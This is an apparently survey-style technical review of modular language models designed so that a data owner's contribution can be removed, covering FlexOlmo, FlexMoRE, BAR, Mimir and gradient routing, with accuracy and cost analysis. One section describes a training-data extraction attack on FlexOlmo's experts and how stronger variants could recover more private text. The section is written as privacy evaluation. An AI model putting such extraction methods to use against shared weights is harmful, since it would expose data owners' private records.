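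A newer experiment supports this. Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DivMoE*, trained four copies of Qwen3-1.7B on math, code, academic text and web pages, cut each feedforward network in two, and made the router take its two experts for each token from different subjects. After 500 billion tokens of joint training, the model averaged 55.6 on fifteen tests. It scored 52.5 without the rule and BTX scored 51.6. An MoE whose experts all came from a single model was close behind at 51.1. Forcing the experts to mix helped even on math and programming tests. (The HumanEval score for what appears to be the same model is 49.0 in one table and 25.6 in another, so small differences deserve some caution.)

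Specialisation matters a great deal when models never train together, as the random split in Branch-Train-Merge showed, but much less after enough joint training. A developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has some reason to start experts on different subjects, but little reason to keep them separate afterwards.

### How much training to share

Any design that copies a seed model requires choosing how long to train the seed before training the copies separately. Li and colleagues got the best results with about 40 to 60 percent of the compute in the shared stage, though anything from 20 to 80 percent worked nearly as well. In BTX, the seed's training accounted for about 80 percent of all tokens, simply because the seed was an existing model, Llama-2.

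Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, worked out the best division for models that stay separate. They sorted a web corpus into K = 16 groups by topic, trained a seed on D tokens from the whole corpus, and then trained one copy per group on D′ tokens each. The total is D + K·D′. A token of shared training helps all sixteen copies, while a token of specialised training helps only one, but may help it more. Since one extra token for every copy costs sixteen tokens, splitting starts to pay when it lowers the total loss L sixteen times as much as one extra shared token would:

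∂L/∂D′ = K · ∂L/∂D

Seto and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and it predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-weight models with an average error of 0.012. For a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on 720 billion tokens in total, they used 340 billion for shared training, which left about 24 billion for each copy. The 2.7-billion-weight model got 220 billion shared tokens, roughly 63 percent of the number it could train on with the same compute. At both sizes, the split models beat a single model trained only on the whole corpus by 1.5 to 2 points on question-answering tests. Larger models need more shared training before splitting helps, but the best shared fraction falls as total training increases.

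Deleting a copy cannot remove what was learned in the shared stage, but much of the training can happen after that stage, which is encouraging for removal. However, the sixteen groups came from the same corpus as the seed's text, so the seed had also been trained on each copy's subject in these experiments. Seto and colleagues suggest that developers could train the seed on shareable text and only the copies on private data. They did not test this, and a copy would probably need longer specialised training if the seed had never seen similar data.

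## FlexOlmo: experts trained by the data owners

FlexOlmo has no equivalent of Branch-Train-MiX's last stage, in which the whole model trains on everyone's text and strict removal is lost. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released FlexOlmo in July 2025 for organisations that have useful text but cannot share it, such as hospitals, banks and publishers. Each owner trains an expert on its own computers and shares only the expert's weights. Ai2's method then combines the experts into one model without training them together.

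Shi and colleagues required that the design work without anyone having access to all the data at once, and that deleting a module completely remove its owner's data. Some owners would delete their module when a licence expires. Experts could also be switched on and off for different people. A coding assistant could use an internal repository only for engineers with access to it, and a research team could switch on an expert trained on toxic text that is off in the public version. This switching has to work immediately, which rules out retraining.

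### What each owner trains

Ai2 first trains an ordinary model of 7 billion weights on public text. Each owner downloads this public model and turns it into a small MoE with two experts per layer, both copies of that layer's feedforward network. The owner then trains only one of the copies and its row in the router on their own documents, keeping the other copy, the attention layers and the embeddings frozen.

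Each owner trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the public one, because experts trained alone drift too far apart to work together later. The new expert learns to supplement the public one. All the owners use the same frozen network, so their experts stay fairly compatible even though no two of them train together. When Shi and colleagues left the frozen copy out of training for a model with four experts, its average benchmark score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9.

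Freezing the shared weights also makes deletion simple. *Branch-Train-MiX* averages the attention layers of its separate copies, and so does the newer method in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), which needs no joint training. In the newer method, deleting an expert leaves its contribution in the averaged weights unless the developer recalculates the average without it. The paper recommends keeping the full average when perfect unlearning isn't necessary. FlexOlmo needs no such recalculation because its data owners don't change the shared weights.

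### Building a router from separate rows

A router normally learns by comparing all the experts on all the text, which would require pooling the data. FlexOlmo instead assembles its router matrix W from rows that the owners train separately:

W = [r_pub ; r₁ ; … ; rₙ], with scores sᵢ = rᵢ · x

Here x is the token's vector, r_pub is the public expert's row, and rᵢ is the row for owner i. Merging the experts just means stacking these rows in each layer.

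Each owner sets its row's starting value with an existing model, GritLM-7B, which turns a whole document into a vector. The owner runs 1,000 of its documents through GritLM and averages the results:

rᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) · Σ E(d), summed over the documents d in the sample Sᵢ

E(d) is GritLM's vector for document d. The row therefore starts by pointing towards the owner's typical text. Training then adjusts it along with the expert, while r_pub stays frozen. When Shi and colleagues started the rows from random numbers, the trained rows were very similar, which made it hard to tell the experts apart.

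One weakness remains. The news row only ever competes with the public row during training, so it learns to separate news from general web text and never learns to separate news from Reddit comments or math. After merging, it might win tokens that belong to another expert. To reduce this problem, FlexOlmo adds a negative number bᵢ, the bias, to each owner's score. An owner's expert then beats the public one only if

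rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

With the bias, the new expert must score higher by a margin to be selected, so during training it receives only the text that suits it best. The bias modestly raised the four-expert model's average, from 45.8 to 46.7.

Here is an invented example with four experts, two of them active, and a token whose vector is x = (2, 1). Shi and colleagues' released model, unlike Mixtral, applies the softmax before dropping the lower-scoring experts, so the remaining weights add up to less than 1.

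| Expert | Router row | Bias | Score | Weight, all four present | Weight, news row deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| News | (1.0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.46 | – |
| Reddit | (0.6, 0.3) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Math | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With all four experts present, the token goes to the news and public experts. Deleting the news expert and its row sends the token to the public and Reddit experts instead. The other three scores stay at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.3, because no remaining part of the model was trained on the news archive. If the news owner had never joined, merging the other experts would have produced exactly the same model.

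### Size and cost

The released settings are enough to work out the model's size. Token vectors have 4,096 numbers, the model has 32 layers, and each feedforward network has three matrices (one more than the basic kind) with an inner width of 11,008. One expert therefore has

3 × 4,096 × 11,008 × 32 ≈ 4.33 billion weights

The attention layers add 2.15 billion weights and the embeddings and output matrix another 0.82 billion, so the experts share about 3 billion. The original public model consists of these shared weights and one expert, for a total of 7.3 billion. With eight experts, the model has 37.6 billion weights, of which it uses about 20.3 billion per token when four experts are active. Shi and colleagues give these totals as 37 and 20 billion.

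So each token passes through almost three times as many weights as in the public model. Shi and colleagues chose four active experts because MMLU scores levelled off beyond that number.

Training the public model on a trillion tokens took 512 H100 GPUs three days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many. An owner would need roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, allowing for the second feedforward network that every token passes through. A large company or hospital group could probably afford this, but it would also need engineers to run the training.

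Memory is a bigger obstacle. Every new owner adds 4.33 billion weights, however little text it has, so a hundred owners would add more than 430 billion. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) acknowledges that full-size experts work for a handful of contributors but don't scale easily. The post describes how Danish Foundation Models, a project building open models for Danish, ran into this limit and developed FlexMoRE, a version with much smaller experts.

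### Seven stand-ins for private data

Shi and colleagues had no real private archives, so they assembled FlexMix, a collection of one public set, made from a general web crawl, and seven sets that stand in for closed data. The last column shows how many times an expert would go through its set in 50 billion tokens of training.

| Set | Billions of tokens | Passes in 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
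| Public web text | 2,370 | – |
| Creative writing | 201.9 | 0.2 |
| News | 158.0 | 0.3 |
| Educational text from scanned PDFs | 102.2 | 0.5 |
| Code | 83.0 | 0.6 |
| Academic papers | 58.6 | 0.9 |
| Math | 20.3 | 2.5 |
| Reddit | 9.9 | 5.1 |

These sets are far larger than most single publishers' archives, and each mixes text from many owners. A classifier picked out the news articles from the same web crawl as the public text, and another of its categories supplied the creative writing. Deleting the news expert would therefore remove thousands of publishers at once, much as in DEMix.

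The Reddit set is the least realistic. Shi and colleagues searched Reddit using questions adapted from the MMLU exam, kept 151 forums that matched well, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as academic questions and answers. In a separate trial, the rewriting raised MMLU accuracy from 62 to 66 percent. The data therefore prepared the Reddit expert for one of the benchmarks in a way that a real Reddit archive would not have.

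### Accuracy with four experts

Most of the comparisons use a smaller model with experts for public text, math, educational text and code. The first column of scores below averages six groups of general tests, including MMLU, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. The overall average covers these six groups plus math and code.

| Model | General | Math | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
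| Public model | 47.7 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Public model further trained on math | 45.2 | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, joint tuning on public text only | 49.4 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 50.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned on public text | 52.4 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted MoE, equal compute | 49.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
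| Unrestricted MoE, equal data | 55.3 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

Branch-Train-MiX relies heavily on pooled data and did poorly without it. Shi and colleagues' rules barred closed datasets from its joint training stage, so they tuned it on public text alone. It scored 16.8 on math, although one of the models combined to make it scored 50.4. They attribute the low score partly to the public-only tuning and partly to the separate models having drifted apart. Branch-Train-Merge, which needs no tuning, was the strongest of the older methods and beat FlexOlmo on code.

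The last two rows show what FlexOlmo loses by keeping the data sources separate. Both are ordinary MoEs that started from the public model and then trained on all the text together. At equal compute, the unrestricted MoE trains on half as much data as FlexOlmo and scores slightly lower. Trained on the same data, which takes twice the compute, it scores 3.7 points higher. Shi and colleagues describe FlexOlmo as slightly behind in this comparison, but on code the gap is nearly ten points. A developer with enough compute and legal access to all the text would get a better model by pooling the data.

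Small differences in this table mean little because each subtask had only 100 questions. Shi and colleagues also say in the conference version that repeating the training runs to get error bars would have been too expensive.

### Accuracy with eight experts

The full model adds experts for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit. The tests had 1,000 questions per subtask. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored the news articles and poems that the models wrote.

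| Model | General | Math | News writing | Poems | Scientific papers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 47.5 | 8.2 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 1.1 | 42.4 |
| Specialist for the subject | – | 53.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 52.0 | 21.0 | – |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 50.3 | 23.1 | 73.6 | 54.4 | 46.3 | 24.0 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.1 | 52.1 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 54.4 | 18.6 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 52.2 | 48.5 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 54.3 | 17.2 | 52.4 |

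Each specialist is a dense model trained further on one dataset, with no weights frozen. The specialists lose much of the original model's ability in other areas. The news specialist scored only 2.5 on math, and the creative writing specialist fell from 55.9 to 31.5 on MMLU. FlexOlmo keeps the general ability and most of the specialist skill, though it scores below the specialists on poems, code and math.

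Shi and colleagues claim an average improvement of 41 percent over the public model, but their tables don't support that number. The rise from 36.9 to 47.8 is 30 percent, and the rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is 24 percent. Averaging the percentage gains on the separate benchmarks gives well over 100 percent, because code scores started near zero. The 41 percent figure appears without explanation in both the August 2025 revision and the conference version. Their other headline figure, a 10.1 percent lead over Branch-Train-Merge, matches both tables.

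Even the 24 percent gain depends heavily on math and code, which the public model could hardly do. On the general tests, the gain is about 10 percent in both experiments.

### A comparison with a finished model

The August 2025 revision also tests the method on a stronger base. Ai2 had already trained OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, by taking a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and training it on about 150 billion more. Shi and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of further training compute for three experts, one for public data, one for math and one for code.

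Their version averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2. Math rose from 42.6 to 51.0 and code from 13.3 to 18.9, while the score on the nine multiple-choice tests stayed at 77.8. Nobody had to keep data private here, so the result suggests that separate experts can sometimes be worth having for accuracy alone.

However, with all three experts active, the model needs about 2.5 times as much compute per token. For a model with many users, that could soon outweigh the gain of three points of accuracy. A dense model with as many active weights as the three-expert model might be a fairer comparison, but Shi and colleagues didn't train one. The conference version omits the OLMo 2 comparison.

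### Switching off the news expert

To demonstrate opting out, Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert from the eight-expert model and ran the tests again. The news-writing score fell, but the scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

This is the desired result, but the test leaves little room for a large effect. Each model read the first 32 tokens of a short article and continued it, and the judge scored the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. The public model, trained on text with the news filtered out, already scored 76.0, and the full FlexOlmo scored 80.7. Deleting the expert should therefore lower the score by about five points at most, unless the remaining experts interfere with each other.

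The judge also didn't check facts. A model could lose everything it had learned from an investigation and still write a fluent paragraph in newspaper style. Questions about events that only the news set covered would have been more informative.

### Extracting documents from the weights

An owner who keeps its documents private still shares weights trained on them, and language models sometimes memorise their training text. To measure how much an attacker could recover, Shi and colleagues gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the math set and generated ten 256-token continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

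| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no math set | 0.1% |
| Dense model trained on the math set | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with its math expert | 0.7% |

In a check on the attack, it recovered 60 percent of the documents from a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset. The 0.1 percent recovered from the public model seems to come from predictable text, where the opening largely determines the rest.

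So about 70 of the 10,000 documents could be extracted from FlexOlmo, roughly 60 more than from the public model. This may be tolerable for a textbook publisher, but 60 patient records would be a serious breach for a hospital. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect the weights, usually by adding noise. Each owner could decide independently whether to use it, but Shi and colleagues didn't test how much it would reduce accuracy.

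The FlexOlmo paper also argues that 0.7 percent is probably close to the worst case, because the math set was the smallest and its expert went through it three times. But by the paper's own statistics, the Reddit set is half the size, and its expert would have gone through it about five times. An attacker would mostly recover GPT-4o mini's rewritten questions from that set, so Reddit users may be safer than this suggests. An attacker could also generate far more than ten continuations, or run the math expert with only the public expert beside it, so that no other experts dilute its output. The 0.7 percent therefore looks more like the result of one moderately strong attack than an upper limit.

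All these figures were measured with the math expert switched on, so they show what an owner risks by taking part but not whether anything remains after the owner leaves.

### Whether removal is strict

In the basic design, training on the news archive changes only one expert and one router row per layer, and removing the archive deletes both. DEMix and Branch-Train-MiX cannot remove their original sources as completely.

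After merging, Ai2 can optionally train all the router rows together on 5 billion tokens of text, all of it public. Shi and colleagues choose some of this text to resemble each owner's private data. They train a small classifier on 250,000 private documents and 250,000 public ones, then select the public documents it rates most likely to be private. The classifier was more than 95 percent accurate for every private dataset.

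No router row trains on a private document, so the tuned model still satisfies the literal definition of strict removal. But the private data influences the tuning, both because it determines which public documents the router is tuned on and because the owner's expert is active while the other rows adjust to it. If the owner later withdraws, the remaining rows differ from what they would have been had the owner never joined. Removal is then no longer exact by the stricter test of matching a model retrained without the source.

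The amount of information involved is probably tiny. Eight rows of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers come to about a million of the model's 37.6 billion weights, and they only control which experts run. They probably couldn't store a recognisable article. An owner mainly concerned about someone reproducing its text could reasonably ignore this, but it might matter to an owner whose contract promises no remaining influence.

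Repeating the tuning without the departed owner would fix the problem, and tuning on 5 billion tokens takes little compute compared with the original training. This works for permanent withdrawals but less well for switching experts on and off by user, since seven optional experts can form 128 combinations, and each would need its own tuned router for the removal to be exact.

### The price of leaving the router untuned

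A cautious developer could skip the tuning. In Shi and colleagues' results, this lowers the score by only about one point, from 52.4 to 51.3. The result is different for the model that Ai2 released for download, which has seven experts because the educational one is missing. Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T*, the download page for the public model, lists the seven-expert model's scores with and without tuning.

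| Model | General | Math | News writing | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 47.5 | 8.2 | 76.0 | 1.1 | 42.4 |
| Released FlexOlmo, untuned | 42.7 | 25.4 | 55.8 | 10.6 | 39.3 |
| Released FlexOlmo, tuned | 51.9 | 47.7 | 79.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |

Without tuning, the released model is worse on average than the public model it started from. The missing educational expert can't account for this, since the tuned version also lacks it and does nearly as well as the paper's eight-expert model. Ai2 doesn't explain the difference. The released version may lack part of the router recipe, or untuned merging may be less reliable than the paper's results suggest.

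An outside evaluation is consistent with this. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested the released experts on the same six groups of general tests. Their mixture of full-size experts averaged 45.46, nearer to Ai2's score for the untuned version than to its score for the tuned one, and a little below its score for the public model. The comparison is rough because details of the testing may differ. They studied accuracy and size, and didn't try to extract any data.

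If leaving the router untuned lowers the score by one point, developers can guarantee exact removal with almost no loss in performance once the experts exist. If it lowers the score by nearly thirteen, most developers will tune the router and either accept that removal is very slightly inexact or retune it whenever a data owner leaves.

### Text that is also somewhere else

The guarantee covers an owner's dataset but not copies of the same text elsewhere. Shi and colleagues designed the sets not to overlap, but they used a classifier to separate news from the public crawl, and any articles it missed stayed in the public set. The frozen public model would have learned those articles, and would retain that knowledge after the news expert was deleted. The math set also contains web pages, so it could share material with the crawl.

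A real publisher would face the same problem on a larger scale, because the crawl would contain syndicated and pirated copies of its text, and other owners' archives might too. Before training the public model, a developer would have to search the public training set for each future owner's text, which is difficult if the owners haven't joined yet and won't show anyone their documents. An owner could search that set itself and send back a list of matches, but the expensive trillion-token run may be over by then.

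FlexOlmo is therefore best suited to text that has never been public, such as internal reports or medical records. Its guarantee would also be valid for newspapers and forums, but it would cover less of what they probably care about because their material is already all over the web.

### Control after the weights are released

Ai2 tells contributors that they can deactivate their data at any time. This is true if one company runs the model on its own servers and honours the request, but not if anyone can download the experts, as with FlexOlmo. Someone who already has a copy of the news expert can keep using it, or add it back to the model after Ai2 has removed it. Owners who want a right of withdrawal would do better to give their expert only to a host bound by contract.

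Further training can also undo the separation. If a developer merges the experts and then trains the whole model to follow instructions, the shared weights adjust to answers that the private experts helped to produce. FlexOlmo stops at pretraining, and Ai2 later built BAR, a system that gives each expert its own post-training.

Ai2 also promises contributors attribution whenever the model uses their data, which would help anyone hoping to be paid by use. The router's output shows which experts processed each token. But four of the eight experts are active in each of the 32 layers, so nearly every owner could claim some part in nearly every answer. The routing weights could be used to divide the credit, but the answer might have been the same without an expert that had a large weight. Deleting the expert and comparing the answers would be a more direct test, but it would require running the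 model again for each owner.

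## FlexMoRE and BAR: smaller experts, and experts with their own post-training

Two systems from 2026 build on FlexOlmo, and each addresses one of its weaknesses. FlexMoRE makes the experts much smaller and keeps FlexOlmo's strict removal. BAR gives each expert its own post-training, a stage FlexOlmo leaves out, which teaches a model to follow instructions. BAR as released loses strict removal, though a developer could restore most of it with little extra work.

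### Storing only the difference

A FlexOlmo expert starts as a copy of the public feedforward network. FlexMoRE stores only the changes that training makes to this copy, compressed into a low-rank adapter. Developers already use such adapters to fine-tune models with fewer resources.

Each of the three weight matrices in a FlexOlmo feedforward network measures 11,008 by 4,096, which makes 45.1 million weights. An adapter of rank r approximates the difference between the owner's matrix and the public one as the product of two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows:

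W_owner ≈ W_public + B·A

B contains 11,008 × r weights and A contains r × 4,096, so the adapter has 15,104 × r. At rank 16 that is about 242,000, or about half a percent of the full matrix. With three matrices in each of 32 layers, the expert shrinks from 4.33 billion weights to about 23 million. The adapter stops saving space at a rank of about 2,985, where B and A together are as large as the matrix they replace.

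Pirchert and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen, derived their adapters from the six experts that Ai2 had released, without training them. They subtracted the public weights from each expert and applied a singular value decomposition to the difference, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping the first r patterns gives the closest possible approximation of rank r. An owner still has to train a full-size expert first, so the method saves memory in the finished model but no training compute. Owners could in principle train small adapters from the start.

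Each adapter depends only on the public weights and one owner's expert, and the researchers skipped FlexOlmo's optional router tuning. Deleting an adapter and its router row is therefore strict removal, although they didn't test it. The design also allows one adapter to build on another, so withdrawing the first would disable the second too, much as withdrawing DEMix's medical papers would mean deleting the COVID-19 expert.

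### Better scores from smaller experts

Pirchert and colleagues tested each expert at full size and as adapters of many ranks, running it alongside the public expert on FlexOlmo's six groups of general tests.

| Expert | Score at full size | Best adapter rank | Weights in adapter | Score with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 44.98 | 512 | 743 million | 45.49 |
| Creative writing | 44.92 | 16 | 23 million | 46.05 |
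| Math | 47.81 | 2,048 | 2.97 billion | 47.17 |
| News | 44.57 | 64 | 93 million | 46.31 |
| Academic papers | 45.33 | 2,048 | 2.97 billion | 45.66 |
| Reddit | 42.21 | 512 | 743 million | 45.22 |

Five of the six experts scored higher after compression. The best mixture combined all six adapters with the public expert and used four experts per token. It averaged 47.18, compared with 45.46 for the full-size experts, and had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion. Its ranks ranged from 1 for news to 2,048 for math, and the math adapter made up 2.97 billion of the 3.45 billion weights that the adapters added. When every adapter had the same rank, the best average was 45.60, barely above that of the full-size experts. The researchers chose the ranks using the experts' scores on one of the six test groups, which tilts the comparison slightly in FlexMoRE's favour.

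Surprisingly, discarding most of what an expert learned improves it. The choice of tests probably explains much of this. They cover general knowledge and reasoning, which the public model already had, but not news writing, poems or code. In Ai2's measurements, the public model alone scored 47.5 on the same six groups of tests, about as much as the best FlexMoRE mixture, though details of the testing may differ. Shrinking the experts may therefore help mainly by undoing harm that the full-size ones did to general ability.

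The rank-1 news adapter has about 1.45 million weights to store what its expert learned from 50 billion tokens of news, so it can't hold many facts. Deleting it would be strict removal but would change very little. A publisher hoping to be paid for its contribution would have reason to ask for a test on news itself.

### Reasoning and knowledge

The best rank varied widely by task. The median best rank across the six experts was 4 for MMLU, 32 for a group of question-answering tests, and about 2,900 for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. That last figure is almost exactly the rank at which an adapter stops saving memory. In mixtures with four active experts, each doubling of the rank raised scores on BIG-Bench Hard by about 0.7 points and lowered them on question answering by about 0.3 points.

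Pirchert and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks need more capacity because they are more complex. They may be right, but the math expert accounts for much of the pattern. On BIG-Bench Hard it gained 1.1 points per doubling of rank, while the code expert gained 0.3 and the news expert gained nothing. The math expert was also the only one that compression made worse overall. Math training evidently taught the model something that helps on these tests, and cutting the rank removed some of it.

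The knowledge tests mostly cover facts the public model has already learned, so a bigger adapter adds little and can disrupt more of what the model learned. Facts found only in an owner's documents might need a much higher rank than 4, and these facts matter most for removal.

### Plans and practice in Denmark

FlexMoRE came from Danish Foundation Models, a project run by several universities and the Alexandra Institute with government funding. Hospitals, public bodies and smaller companies in Denmark often have text they cannot share for legal or commercial reasons. According to Ai2, the project ultimately aims to let users download only the experts for the languages and subjects they need and run them together on their own machines. A hospital could then train an expert on its own records and share only an adapter.

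This is still a plan. The FlexMoRE experiments used Ai2's existing experts and no hospital or government data. In June 2026, the University of Southern Denmark's *Danish language model project enters a new phase* described a more conventional arrangement, in which researchers store and work on datasets from libraries and media organisations on the national computing platform UCloud. It described broader implementation as a future step.

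Mimir, the model that people can use today, has no removable experts. In *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*, Lundgreen (2026) calls it the project's strongest result to date, and its licence permits commercial use. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mimir* as a single network of 1.78 billion weights. They trained the first version on 161 datasets mixed together.

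Two of the Danish sources, the library service DBC and the encyclopedia Lex.dk, supplied text by agreement and did not allow its public release. The team turned this text into exercises, such as summarising a book description or answering a question from an encyclopedia article, and trained on those instead of the documents. When they tried to extract training text from the first version, they found verbatim stretches of 50 tokens or more in at most 0.015 percent of the documents in any category.

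If Lex.dk withdrew its permission, the team would have to retrain the model. Training the first version took eight GPUs just under three weeks, so at this size removable experts would solve a fairly small problem. The hospitals have a different problem because they can't send their records to UCloud in the first place, and FlexMoRE would help with that in a way Mimir doesn't.

### Post-training each expert separately

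BAR, short for Branch-Adapt-Route, starts from a 7-billion-weight model that can already chat and follow instructions. Morrison and colleagues added four experts, for math, code, tool use (calling outside programs) and safety (refusing harmful requests). Each expert covers one skill and learns from datasets with many origins, so none corresponds to a single data owner.

As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen anchor, here a copy of the starting model's feedforward networks. The expert's own weights start from an earlier version of the model, from before any post-training. The math and code experts go through all three stages below, while the tool use and safety experts get only instruction tuning.

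| Stage | Training material | Shared weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Large amounts of text on the subject | None |
| Instruction tuning | Requests paired with good answers | Embeddings and output matrix |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems whose answers a program can check | All, including attention |

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing all shared weights didn't work for post-training. With frozen embeddings, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model without tool training. Unfreezing the embeddings and the output matrix raised this to 46.4, because tool calls use special tokens that the model had never learned to read or write. In math, reinforcement learning made no progress while the shared weights stayed frozen. Morrison and colleagues suspect that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feedforward networks store well, whereas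 post-training changes behaviour that also depends on attention.

The four experts finish with slightly different shared weights, which BAR averages. It then joins the anchor and the experts into one MoE and trains only the router, on 5 percent of the instruction data from all four subjects.

The table compares the result with two ordinary models trained on all four subjects together. The last column averages seven categories, including knowledge and reasoning, where the models differ little.

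| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| BAR | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Joint post-training only | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 47.8 |
| Joint mid-training and post-training | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 50.5 |

BAR's lead over joint post-training may not come entirely from separating the experts, because its math and code experts also had mid-training. The model in the last row had mid-training too and scored 1.4 points higher than BAR, mostly because of code, but BAR did better on safety. Morrison and colleagues explain that when one model goes through every stage in turn, late reinforcement learning on math and code weakens its earlier safety training, which separate experts avoid. Chat skills dropped by ten points despite the frozen anchor.

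BAR also uses far more compute per token than either joint model, because it runs all five experts, or roughly 25 billion weights compared with 7 billion. With only two experts active, its average score fell to 38.8 and its math score to 23.4, no better than the starting model's. The math expert had scored 55.8 when paired only with the anchor, so the router must often have failed to select it for math questions. The expert's label is therefore a poor guide to when the model uses it.

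### Removal after averaging

Only math and code went through reinforcement learning, so only their experts changed the attention layers. If Δ_math and Δ_code stand for those changes, the averaged attention weights are

W = W_start + (Δ_math + Δ_code) / 4

Removal is not strict, because deleting the math expert leaves a quarter of Δ_math in every attention layer, the math expert's share of the averaged embeddings, and a router trained on math questions. What remains in the attention layers is probably small, since reinforcement learning used a step size less than a hundredth of the one for instruction tuning, but the embeddings changed at the full rate.

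Branch-Train-MiX has a similar problem after its joint stage, but BAR's is much easier to repair because its experts never trained together. To remove the math expert, a developer who kept each expert's version of the shared weights could average the other three versions, which gives W_start + Δ_code/3 for attention, and then retrain the router without math data. No remaining weight would then contain an update from the datasets used only for the math expert. Outsiders could also do this, because Ai2's *BAR* lists each single-expert version as available to download for research and education. Switching experts on and off for individual users would be as awkward as with FlexOlmo's tuned router, since each of the 16 combinations would need its own averaged weights and router.

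Morrison and colleagues built the model up one expert at a time and added the safety expert last. Comparing the model before and after that step gives a rough idea of what rebuilding it without the safety expert would do. The safety score would be 74.9 instead of 94.0, and no other category would differ by more than two points. Unlike Shi and colleagues, who deleted FlexOlmo's news expert, they never deleted an expert from the finished model.

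But 74.9 is well above the starting model's 51.3. The gain seems to come from general instruction data, which the researchers mixed into every expert's training to preserve its chat skills. After instruction tuning, the math expert scored 72.7 on safety with this data and 43.2 without it. Removing the safety expert would therefore remove its special datasets but leave much of the safety skill in place.

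Replacing an older code expert with one trained on newer data and with added reinforcement learning raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9. Replacing a math expert trained without reinforcement learning with one that had it raised the math score from 43.2 to 56.2. In both cases, scores in the other categories changed by less than two points, and the other experts needed no retraining.

Adding k subjects one at a time to a jointly trained model means processing 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k+1)/2 subject datasets, because each addition repeats all the earlier ones. BAR trains one expert per subject and processes each dataset once, so four subjects require four datasets' worth of training instead of ten, plus brief router training. Replacing the starting model, however, whether to improve it or to withdraw something from its training data, means retraining all four experts, because they were trained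 beside its frozen weights.

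## Gradient routing and GRAM: small modules beside a shared core

FlexOlmo and BAR train each expert in a separate run, with most of the other weights frozen. Gradient routing uses a single training run and restricts which weights each piece of text can update. The most developed design that uses it is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio built with Anthropic and published in July 2026. GRAM gives a model a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. An operator could leave the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

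### Choosing which weights learn

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes predictions from the text, and a backward pass, in which the training program computes a gradient for each weight. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the prediction error. DEMix separates sources in the forward pass by running each text only through its own source's expert.

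Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and masked the gradients instead. The whole network can help to predict a text, but the text's label determines which parts it may change. For a part of the network with output a, the rule is

output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output equals a whether the mask m is 1 or 0, but training on the text changes the weights that produced a only if m is 1.

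Suppose a network predicts a number by adding the outputs of a core and a module. The core gives 3, the module gives 1, and the right answer is 6. Ordinary training would change both outputs, perhaps raising the core to 4 and the module to 2. Masking the core's gradient keeps the core at 3, so the module rises to 3. Either way, the network now predicts 6. Deleting the module then leaves 4 after ordinary training, but 3 after training with the mask, the same as the core's original output.

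Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed words from stories about forests and trees to them, and deleted the neurons after training. The method worked surprisingly well even when some forest stories had no label and were treated as ordinary text. Deleting the neurons then removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than retraining without the labelled ones did, although it also made the model worse at the other stories. With DEMix, deleting the forest expert improved predictions of forest stories unless every forest story was labelled.

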